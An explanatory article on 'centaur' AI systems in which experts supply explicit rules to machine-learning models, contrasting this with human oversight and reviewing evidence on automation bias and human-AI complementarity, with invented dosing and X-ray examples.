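# Centaur AI systems, in which people supply the symbolic knowledge the machine depends on

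## What a centaur AI system is and how it differs from human oversight

A centaur AI system combines people with a learning machine, and the people supply part of the knowledge the machine reasons with. They state that knowledge explicitly, as rules, named concepts or exact specifications, and can read and change it later. The system performs worse without the people. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Other writers use it differently, in one case with nearly the opposite meaning.

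This sense of the term comes from the Centaur AI Institute, a non-profit research organisation based in California. Its statement of purpose describes systems in which people "provide and interact with symbolic knowledge" and are essential to the AI. Symbolic knowledge here means knowledge in readable units with a defined meaning. The institute is funded by government research grants and donations, relies mostly on volunteers, and owns a company that advises businesses. Its main public representative is the computer scientist Alexander Gray, who gave the overview lectures on both days of its free online course in August 2026, the *Neuro-Symbolic AI Summer School 2026*. Gray, a former Georgia Tech professor, earlier led an IBM research programme on the same subject and co-founded the machine-learning company Skytree, according to the university's page on Gray.

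The institute wants AI that people can rely on where failure is unacceptable, as in medicine, law, defence, transport and finance. It objects that developers of current systems pick enormous datasets, start the training and hope for the best, and that nobody has a fine-grained way to understand or modify what happens inside these systems. It hypothesises that combining learning with explicit knowledge can resolve many, perhaps most, of the problems that keep AI out of such work.

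The statement of purpose does not define "essential". A removal test gives the word some meaning by measuring what the system loses without the person, or without the knowledge the person supplied. The two losses can differ, as the dosing example below shows.

### Neural networks, symbolic knowledge and the methods that join them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. A network trained on a million X-rays labelled with diagnoses can become good at diagnosing X-rays. What it learns is spread across the weights, and usually no single weight represents "fracture", so a doctor who thinks the network has learned something wrong about fractures has no specific place in it to enter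 a correction.

A doctor can write symbolic knowledge into the system. This knowledge can be a rule such as "If the kidneys clear this drug slowly, halve the dose", a named concept such as "bone spur", or a constraint such as "no surgeon operates in two rooms at once". It can also be a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do that a computer can check the program against. A rule with variables covers more cases than any list of examples. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) uses the relation "greater than": when one thing exceeds a second, and the second exceeds a third, the first must also exceed the third, whatever the three things are. This rule holds for towers of blocks of any height and for numbers that appear in no training data.

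Symbolic systems fail when information is missing or the world is messier than their rules allow, and in complex settings their reasoning can take more computation than is available. Neural networks cope with noise and gaps, but they often lack the explicit reasoning that lets a person follow a symbolic system. Neurosymbolic AI refers to methods that combine the two.

d'Avila Garcez describes the combination as a cycle. An algorithm translates rules into the structure and starting weights of a network, the network trains on data, and another algorithm extracts a symbolic description of what the network has learned. People or programs reason over that description and feed the result back into the next round of training. Suppose the extracted description contains the rule "if A, then B". An expert can then ask what the smallest change to A would be that pushes the probability of B below one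 half, and can step in if the answer makes no sense. Extraction is the weak link. The description matches the network only approximately (the technical term for the match is fidelity), and d'Avila Garcez thinks that extracting knowledge from something as large as a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, may be impossible.

Neurosymbolic AI and centaur AI overlap but are not the same. In d'Avila Garcez's cycle, a system can be neurosymbolic even if all its rules come from the network. When people do supply a rule, learning may revise it if it conflicts with the data. A neurosymbolic system is a centaur system only if people put knowledge in, can still inspect and change it, and make a measurable difference by doing so. In d'Avila Garcez's view, taking in and producing text does not make a language model neurosymbolic, because the definition concerns how a system represents knowledge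 and reasons with it.

The argument for building centaur systems from neurosymbolic parts is that people and machines need a common vocabulary of explicit concepts to communicate. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) take up this argument, made earlier by Kambhampati and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*. Somebody first draws up the vocabulary for the task from the human point of view. Developers then tie each concept to something the model can compute, which is difficult because networks process only numbers. People extend and correct the vocabulary as they use it. Scaraggi and colleagues offer a framework and two worked use cases, in driving and in sorting security alerts, and acknowledge that little work yet explicitly joins neurosymbolic methods to human-AI collaboration.

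### Where the idea comes from

The institute traces centaur AI to the 1950s. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), by the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, is the classic statement of the idea. Licklider borrowed the word symbiosis from biology, where it describes relationships like that between the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a particular insect, and the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. In his version, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He was partly motivated by a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures into comparable units.

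Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from some large automated systems of the time, in which the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" because they were meant to be fully automatic but had fallen short. Much present-day human oversight fits that description. In the same 1960 paper, Licklider thought that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most functions eventually, and that the period of partnership might last 10 years or 500.

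The idea of the centaur comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov set up a match in León, Spain, in which each player could use a computer running chess software during the game. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but their match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters with stronger hardware. Kasparov attributed their win to their method of steering the programs. Chess engines have become much stronger since then, so the result may not hold today.

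Kasparov called the format "advanced chess", and others came to call it centaur chess. Prospect's *Why artificial intelligence is no substitute for real learning* (2026) recounts how the word then spread to the Pentagon, where deputy defence secretary Robert Work began promoting "centaur warfighting" in 2015, and later to marketing. The institute added the requirement of symbolic knowledge. Kasparov's players consulted an engine, overruled it or pushed it to look deeper into a position, but they did not change the engine, and it could have played the game alone, so they fit Licklider's description better than the institute's.

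### Other uses of the word

Soroush Saghafian and Lihi Idan, of Harvard, use "centaur" in almost the opposite sense. In *Effective Generative AI* (2024), they describe a centaur as a model that has absorbed human intuition into its weights, a "merge" between person and algorithm where other methods offer only a partnership. Their leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a language model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In the psychology they rely on, intuition is unconscious and hard to put into words. They therefore hesitate over models that learn from reasoning steps written out by people, because such steps are structured, conscious and explainable. A model trained on them alone "might not be considered" a full centaur. A pharmacist's written dosing rule is a prime example of a human contribution under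 the institute's definition but falls short under theirs. They add that their definitions are provisional.

In management research the word describes a way of working. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, watched 244 consultants tackle a business problem with GPT-4 and sorted them by behaviour:

- Cyborgs, 60% of the consultants, kept up a continuous back-and-forth with the AI through every part of the task.
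- Centaurs, 14%, used it for selected subtasks and kept control of both what to do and how.
- Self-automators, 27%, handed over whole workflows and accepted the results with few or no edits.

Of the three groups, the centaurs got the right answer most often. But the consultants chose their own styles, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the consultants themselves. GPT-4 itself did not change in any group, so this is a study of users, and it provides little evidence about how to build a system.

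The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, calls a person whom a machine assists a centaur, and a person who assists a machine a reverse centaur. His example of a reverse centaur is the freelance writer behind a newspaper supplement's summer reading list that included nonexistent books. The writer had to produce work that would once have occupied dozens of people, and Doctorow argues that he was there mainly to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. Prospect extends the label to workers in poorer countries who earn pennies per task for labelling images or correcting chatbots.

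Those workers are essential in the sense that many AI systems would perform worse without them, but that alone does not make them part of a centaur system. They cannot see or change what the system has learned from their labels. A loose reading of the institute's definition would wrongly include them.

The language model Centaur is unrelated to centaur AI systems. Binz and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) trained it to predict how people behave in experiments, using more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments.

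### How a centaur system differs from human oversight

In human oversight, a person monitors, approves or overrides the outputs of a system that could run without that person. A centaur system can look identical from outside, because in both cases an expert and a machine handle the same cases. Three questions distinguish the two.

| Question | Centaur system | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | Before the machine answers, and again whenever the knowledge needs changing | After the machine has produced an output, or during operation if something looks wrong |
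| In what form? | A rule, concept, constraint or specification that applies to every case it covers | An approval, a rejection or an override of a particular output |
| What happens without the person? | The answers themselves get worse, at once if the knowledge goes too, gradually if it stays and ages | The machine produces the same outputs as before, and the errors the person would have stopped get through |

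The question about removal must be asked together with the other two, because results also suffer when a vigilant reviewer who catches many mistakes leaves. That reviewer improves the whole arrangement but does not change how the machine arrives at its answers.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the blood. In the oversight version, a neural network trained on past prescriptions reads a patient's record and recommends a dose, which a nurse approves or rejects. For an 80 kg patient with failing kidneys, the network recommends the usual 1,200 mg because few such patients were in its training data. If the nurse notices, the patient gets a safer dose, but the network still recommends 1,200 mg for the next patient with failing kidneys. The developers may eventually retrain the network on the nurse's rejections, but each rejection records only that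 something was wrong, not why.

In the centaur version, the network only predicts how quickly the patient's kidneys will clear the drug. Pharmacists have written the rules that turn this prediction into a dose. The starting dose is 15 mg per kilogram, halved if predicted clearance is below 30 ml per minute, and the daily maximum is 2,000 mg. For the same 80 kg patient, the starting dose is 1,200 mg, which the rules cut to 600 mg because the network predicts clearance of 25 ml per minute. Some weeks later, a pharmacist notices that dialysis patients are getting too little, because the dialysis machine removes drug that their kidneys cannot. The pharmacist adds an exception that applies to every dialysis patient from then on.

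An error in a rule affects as many patients as a correction does. If the pharmacist types 300 instead of 30, almost everyone in the hospital gets half a dose. If the network predicts a clearance of 45 for a patient whose true clearance is 25, the system applies the rules correctly to a wrong number. Because the rules are readable, someone who checks them can find the typing error.

Without the nurse, the first system goes on recommending doses as before. The second system also runs normally at first if the pharmacists leave, because their rules are still in it. The loss appears later, when a new drug that interacts with the antibiotic comes into use and nobody writes the rule for it. A sharper test is to remove the rules and train a network to go straight from the patient's record to the dose. If the network's doses were equally good, the pharmacists' knowledge was never essential, and the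 second system would not be a centaur system, however carefully they had written the rules.

### In the loop and on the loop

The common terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" blur the distinction because they describe how often a person intervenes, regardless of whether the person contributes any knowledge. Scaraggi and colleagues define a human-in-the-loop system as one in which a person takes an active part in most or all control decisions, and a human-on-the-loop system as one in which the person supervises and takes over only when something fails or something unexpected happens. The nurse who approves every dose is in the loop. If the pumps adjusted doses automatically and the nurse watched a screen for alarms, the nurse would be on the loop. The institute adds to the confusion by using "human-in-the-loop systems" as another name for centaur AI.

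A sensible hospital would probably use both arrangements, with pharmacists writing the rules and a nurse checking each dose. The nurse can see that the patient has a rash, or that the record belongs to somebody else, and the rules won't cover either. The system's builder then has to assess the rules and the nurse's checks separately, because good rules can hide a nurse's inattention, and a careful nurse can make up for bad rules for a long time.

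### What happens when people only review

Reviewing outputs is harder than it looks. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at. Later research named the result automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from the human-factors literature.

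An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice. The within-reader comparison is still strong evidence that expertise only partly protects people.

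*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a similar result from a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were unaided. The effect depends on seniority with language models too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, the models' suggested diagnoses improved the work of less experienced physicians but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Fluent, confident text may plausibly make automation bias worse than older kinds of automated advice did, but the studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly.

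Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. This is a problem for approval screens, where agreeing takes one click and disagreeing usually means filling in a form. Knowing that somebody would evaluate their performance did not stop over a quarter of the consultants in the GPT-4 experiment from handing over the whole task.

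Many laws and policies nonetheless depend on human review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as a danger that overseers should be aware of. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight as the safeguard every regime relies on, but warns that approving each decision, the strongest form of control, is also the slowest and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. It is also much easier for a policy to make officials sign off on decisions than to make them think about those decisions. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green criticised policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, arguing, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises it, that they work as rubber stamps in practice.

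Human review may still be useful despite Green's criticism, and researchers know several ways to improve it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, showing them a range instead of a single figure, asking them for a reason whether they agree or disagree, limiting their workload, and auditing a sample of their approvals. Most of these take time, which is often what the organisation bought the AI to save. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, but in the best-known experiment on it, by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it. The AI's explanations are less dependable. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise.

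*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as one of the controls in a workflow. Automation bias, workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken that control, so whoever relies on it has to test when it operates, how well it works and how it fails. A hospital can do this cheaply by adding known wrong doses to the nurse's queue and counting how many the nurse rejects.

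*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also sets out two conditions for human control. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. Tracing means that someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The pharmacists' rules largely meet both conditions, because each rule contains its reason and has an author. When the nurse rejects a recommendation, that dose changes but the recommender does not. A nurse who is responsible for a model that nobody on the ward can explain or alter is in much the same position as Doctorow's writer, who is there to take the blame.

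People who write rules are still prone to automation bias, though. Language models can now draft dosing rules in seconds, and a pharmacist who approves a hundred of them in one afternoon is reviewing machine output again, with the same temptation to agree. Because the pharmacist is now approving rules instead of individual doses, a careless approval affects every patient the rule covers.

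## Deciding whether people have anything to add

People improve a system's answers only on cases that the machine gets wrong and they would get right. Before anyone writes a rule, the builder needs to know how many such cases there are and whether people can recognise them. The builder can't learn either from overall accuracy, because a doctor who is right 80% of the time may catch most of the errors of a model that is right 90% of the time, or none of them.

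The answer also depends on the standard. Augmentation means the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, means they do better together than either would alone. Augmentation is easy to reach when the AI is strong, because a weak doctor improves a lot by copying a strong model. But the hospital would then do just as well with the model alone.

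### Counting who is right

Suppose a doctor and a model each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture, without seeing each other's answers, and a later scan settles every case.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 74 | 6 |
| Doctor wrong | 16 | 4 |

Of 100 X-rays, the doctor alone gets 80 right and the model alone gets 90. Always picking the right answer when they differ would raise the score to 96. No way of choosing between their answers can do better, because both are wrong on the other 4.

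In practice the doctor sees the model's answer and decides whether to accept it. If the doctor corrects a share p of the 6 correctable model errors, and wrongly overrides the model in a share q of the 16 cases that only the model got right, the team scores 90 + 6p − 16q.

A doctor who always defers to the model scores 90, and one who always ignores it scores 80. The difference comes from 16 cases that only the model gets right and 6 that only the doctor gets right. If the doctor overrules the model in half of the 6 and one in ten of the 16, the team scores 90 + 3 − 1.6 = 91.4. If the doctor overrules it in one in five of the 16, the team scores 89.8, slightly less than the model alone. To improve on the model's score, the doctor must be more than about 2.7 times (16 ÷ 6) as likely to overrule it when only the doctor is right as when only the model is right.

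As a model improves, a doctor has to judge more accurately when to overrule it. Suppose a new version gets 96 of 100 cases right, with 18 that only the model gets right and 2 that only the doctor does. To raise the score, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and even perfect judgement would add only 2 points.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version of this condition, which they call human correction, for questions with two possible answers. Human correction holds when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the person against it. In the X-ray example, that means 6p is greater than 16q. Algorithmic correction holds when decisions that follow the AI against the person are mostly right. If the final decision always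 matches the shared answer when the person and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when both kinds of correction hold, and if the AI is also more accurate than the person, synergy depends only on human correction.

They then looked at seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. The counts also give p and q for each task.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | p | q |
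|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.66 |

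Clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI in each of the first three tasks, which showed synergy, and less accurate in each of the other four, which did not. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to step in.

In the four failures, clinicians seem to have deferred to the AI too little rather than too much. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. But when they started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they still kept theirs 59% to 84% of the time. On the heart traces, they kept 71 of the 83 answers that only they had right, but overrode the AI in 102 of the 173 cases that only it had right. All seven studies asked clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first, a standard remedy for automation bias that may have made them stubborn.

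The sample has only seven tasks, and five of them used a simulated AI. Both tasks with a real AI reached synergy. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, is based on 288 readings. In that study, clinicians sometimes abandoned an answer they shared with the AI, which corrected 10 wrong decisions and made 16 right ones wrong. The ceiling in the X-ray example therefore applies only to people who choose between their own answer and the AI's. People who reconsider an answer they share with the AI can exceed that ceiling or do worse.

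### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest pool of earlier evidence, with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64. Against the better of the two partners they scored −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average the better partner did better alone.

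The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, combinations of the two did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, combinations did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, below the AI's 73%.

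Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. That may be true, but the X-ray example produces the same split without that assumption. Suppose that, when the model disagrees, a doctor keeps 90% of their own right answers and 60% of their wrong ones, much as the clinicians did. With the original table, the team scores 85.8, well below the model's 90. If the two middle cells are swapped, so that the doctor alone scores 90 and the model 80, the same behaviour gives 90.8, which is better than either alone. People who mostly stick to their own judgement will therefore look like good partners on tasks where they outperform the model.

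The kind of task mattered too. Decisions between fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27). Creating open-ended work, such as text or images, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but from only 34 effect sizes, too few to rule out zero. Researchers had spent much effort on AI explanations and confidence scores, but neither made a significant difference to synergy.

Almost all of those experiments predate the spread of language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the evidence in *AutoAnalysis*, with a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and repeat as new papers appear. The agents screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below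 the better partner. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination beats only about 36% of the better partner's results. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments shrinks the gap to 0.20.

Results tended to be better on both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This division of labour is the moderator closest to a centaur system, but the evidence for it is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the labour may also differ from others in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance.

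Using AI agents to do the reviewing adds another risk. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. The researchers' own checks were equally small. But the two meta-analyses share almost no studies and find the same pattern, so that pattern is less likely to come from which studies were selected.

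Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic because its experiments gave people little chance to learn. They recoded all 74 of its studies. A typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers had been right.

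Synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers: synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was reliable. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the reanalysis, presents it in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (October 2026) as a correction to an overly pessimistic reading.

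That claim goes a little beyond the data. No study in the set varied only feedback, and the result for feedback combined with explanations is based on 24 effect sizes. The mechanism is still plausible, because a doctor who never learns which overrides were mistakes has no way to raise p or lower q, and a pharmacist can't tell which rule is missing without learning which doses were wrong.

These experiments mostly test people who use an AI's outputs, not people who supply knowledge to it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI produced. *AutoAnalysis* deliberately excluded rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models. The negative averages are therefore good evidence against assuming that a human reviewer adds accuracy, but they are not evidence for or against systems in which experts write down what they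 know.

### Why it is hard to choose between two answers

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that using a formula to combine the two opinions, in order to avoid human misjudgement, is not safe in general. They assume that the person and the model each give a probability and that both are calibrated: of all the cases to which one of them gives 70%, exactly 70% turn out positive. A formula takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no, for example by averaging them or following whichever party is more confident. Unless it essentially always follows the same party, there are situations in which it does worse than the less accurate of the two.

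An invented example shows how this happens. A doctor and a model estimate the chance of a disease in 150 patients.

- Both give 90% to the same 90 patients, all of whom have the disease.
- Both give 40% to another 40 patients, of whom 20 have it.
- The doctor gives 90% and the model 40% to 10 patients, none of whom has it.
- The doctor gives 40% and the model 90% to the last 10, none of whom has it.

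Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the chance that each of 150 patients has a disease, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives a 90% chance to 100 patients, of whom 90 have the disease, and a 40% chance to the other 50, of whom 20 have it. If each answers yes above 50% and no below, each is right about 120 patients, or 80%. They differ on 20 patients, none of whom has the disease. Averaging their estimates gives 65% for these patients, so the combined answer is yes for all 20 and wrong every time. Averaging is therefore right about 73% of patients, which is worse than either the person or the machine alone, and following whichever is more confident gives the same result.

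Anyone who had seen the joint record of the doctor and the model would know to answer no whenever they disagree, which scores 87%, better than either alone. The doctor's 90% estimate is accurate on average across all the patients who get it, but it is badly wrong for those on whom the model disagrees, and no one could discover this by studying the doctor alone.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining opinions works. The first is that the parties' errors are independent, as in the classic argument for juries, but nobody can guarantee that for a person and a model. The second is that somebody has learned from past cases how the two parties' opinions together predict the right answer, which takes records of what both said and what turned out to be true. The theorem also leaves one small exception, since following a party that is certain and calibrated is always safe.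 One party can therefore make most of the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious errors.

Some written knowledge fits that exception well. A constraint such as "no surgeon operates in two rooms at once" is certain, so a system can reject any schedule that breaks it without knowing how the scheduler's errors relate to the staff's. Most rules of thumb are only likely to hold, and even 95% confidence in one is not enough to use it this way.

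There can be few questions that people get right and a recent model gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, on questions that tested expert knowledge, fact-finding, reading long documents and detecting deception. On the 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the people's majority vote scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%.

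The researchers then sent questions to people when the model's confidence was low. The best version scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, but the experiment was far too small to show whether a gain of that size was real. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them a lot when one of those answers was right, but gave no significant benefit when the model was wrong.

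The participants were members of the public, and some of their questions were graduate-level science, so experts could well have more to add. Even so, the participants caught manipulative social tactics that the model missed, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. A written description might capture this pattern, even though a confidence score does not.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied when a person who does not know how good an AI is can use its forecast and be guaranteed to do better than without it. People are in this position whenever the model or the task is new. If the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to err low where the person errs high, the person can safely improve their forecast by working out how far the AI's forecast is from what their own would have led them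 to expect, and moving a small, fixed fraction of that distance.

If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if γ < δ × N. Here γ is the largest error overlap the person considers possible, δ is the weakest link they consider possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. A careful expert has a small N, so even a modest overlap removes the guarantee. The AI is then useful mainly to people who forecast badly, which is closer to replacing them than to complementing them.

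Byun and Wilder measured how much the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini overlap with people's. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on 7,383 human forecasts of real-world events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried prompts that told the model to argue against the obvious view, look for what people miss, or use different information. Only one of the 12 combinations they tried made the correlation negative, and it cut the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. Newer models may behave differently, but more capable models will not necessarily make errors less like people's.

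Whether people have anything to add can change as the AI improves. The model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has two thresholds of AI ability, one where the AI becomes good enough to help the person and a second where it can replace them. Synergy is possible only between these thresholds, and the gap narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. A builder who finds synergy with this year's AI model should expect to measure again with the next.

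### Testing whether experts know something the data lack

Experts can be less accurate than a model and still have information it lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two factors. The model is given only the first, while the expert sees both but uses them crudely. The model may well predict better overall, but the expert's answers still carry information about the second factor that no algorithm could extract from the first.

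One statistical test checks whether an expert uses information missing from the recorded data, without needing a particular model for comparison. It pairs cases whose recorded data are as similar as possible, then repeatedly swaps the expert's two decisions within pairs at random. If the expert used only the records, the swaps should make little difference to accuracy. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than nearly all the swapped versions do, that is evidence that the expert was drawing on something else.

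The team applied the test to emergency-room patients with acute bleeding in the gut, comparing doctors' decisions to admit or discharge with the nine inputs of a standard risk score. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors were using information the score lacked.

The result depends on which records the model is given. Something the patient said may let a doctor outperform a model that has only nine numbers, but a language model might pick up the same thing from notes of the conversation. In that case, the doctor's advantage would disappear once the hospital gave the model those notes. The test also can't identify what the doctor knew, so its result is only a reason to start interviewing doctors.

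A later method, from *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), narrows the search to groups of patients in which no model of a given type can separate those who have the disease from those who don't. It then checks whether doctors' opinions still predict the outcome within each group. Where they do, even a simple formula based on the doctor's opinion beats every model of that type; otherwise, the method leaves the doctor's opinion out.

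A test of the method used X-rays for atelectasis, a full or partial collapse of the lung. Doctors did not outperform the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for a subset covering nearly 30% of patients. The method can tell whether a new patient belongs to that subset before anyone knows whether the doctor or the algorithm is right. This is more useful to a builder than an average, because it shows which patients to ask doctors about. If an expert can explain how they tell apart the patients in one of these groups, that explanation is the start of a rule.

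### What a supplied rule is worth

A reviewer has to judge each case, but a rule's "if" part fixes in advance which cases it covers. The rule's value, when the system follows it on those cases and the model everywhere else, is easy to calculate:

gain = coverage × (rule accuracy − model accuracy on the covered cases)

Using a rule that covers 5% of cases and is right on 95% of them, where the model is right on 60%, raises overall accuracy by 0.05 × 35, or 1.75 percentage points. Out of 2,000 cases, the rule applies to 100 and gets 95 right, while the model would have got 60 right.

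People are likely to get the model's accuracy on the covered cases wrong, because they usually have only the overall figure. If the model is right on 90% of the covered cases, the same rule raises accuracy by only 0.25 points. If the model is right on 98% of them, the rule lowers accuracy by 0.15 points. The rule is the same in all these situations, and its author would be equally confident in each.

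Widening a rule can also reduce its value. Suppose the pharmacists relax the conditions so that the rule covers another 5% of cases, on which it is right 75% of the time and the model 90%. The extension loses 0.75 points, which lowers the rule's value from 1.75 points to 1. Similarly, in the experiments in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024), where rules labelled examples to help train a model, the rules' precision mattered more than their coverage for the model's accuracy on every dataset tested.

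The formula's gains can be added across rules only if the rules cover different cases. Measuring a rule also takes cases with known answers, and a rule that covers 5% of cases applies to only about 50 of every 1,000. With 50 cases, a gap of 35 points is clear, but a gap of 5 could easily be chance. Experts often know most about rare situations, which have the fewest records, so the builder may have to collect those cases deliberately. Some rules, like the pharmacists' antibiotic rules, cover every case, so their value is the accuracy the system loses when a network replaces them.

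A positive gain does not by itself justify the work. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that synergy, as researchers usually define it, ignores the size of an improvement and the time, training and attention it takes. Synergy is also only relative, so a person who scores 52% and an AI that scores 55% achieve it by scoring 58% together, though nobody should rely on them. An average gain can conceal a loss for one group of patients. These objections apply to rules as well, though most of the effort a rule takes does not grow with the number of cases. The rule above, with its gain of 1.75 points, corrects 35 cases a year in a clinic that sees 2,000 patients and 3,500 in a health system that sees 200,000.

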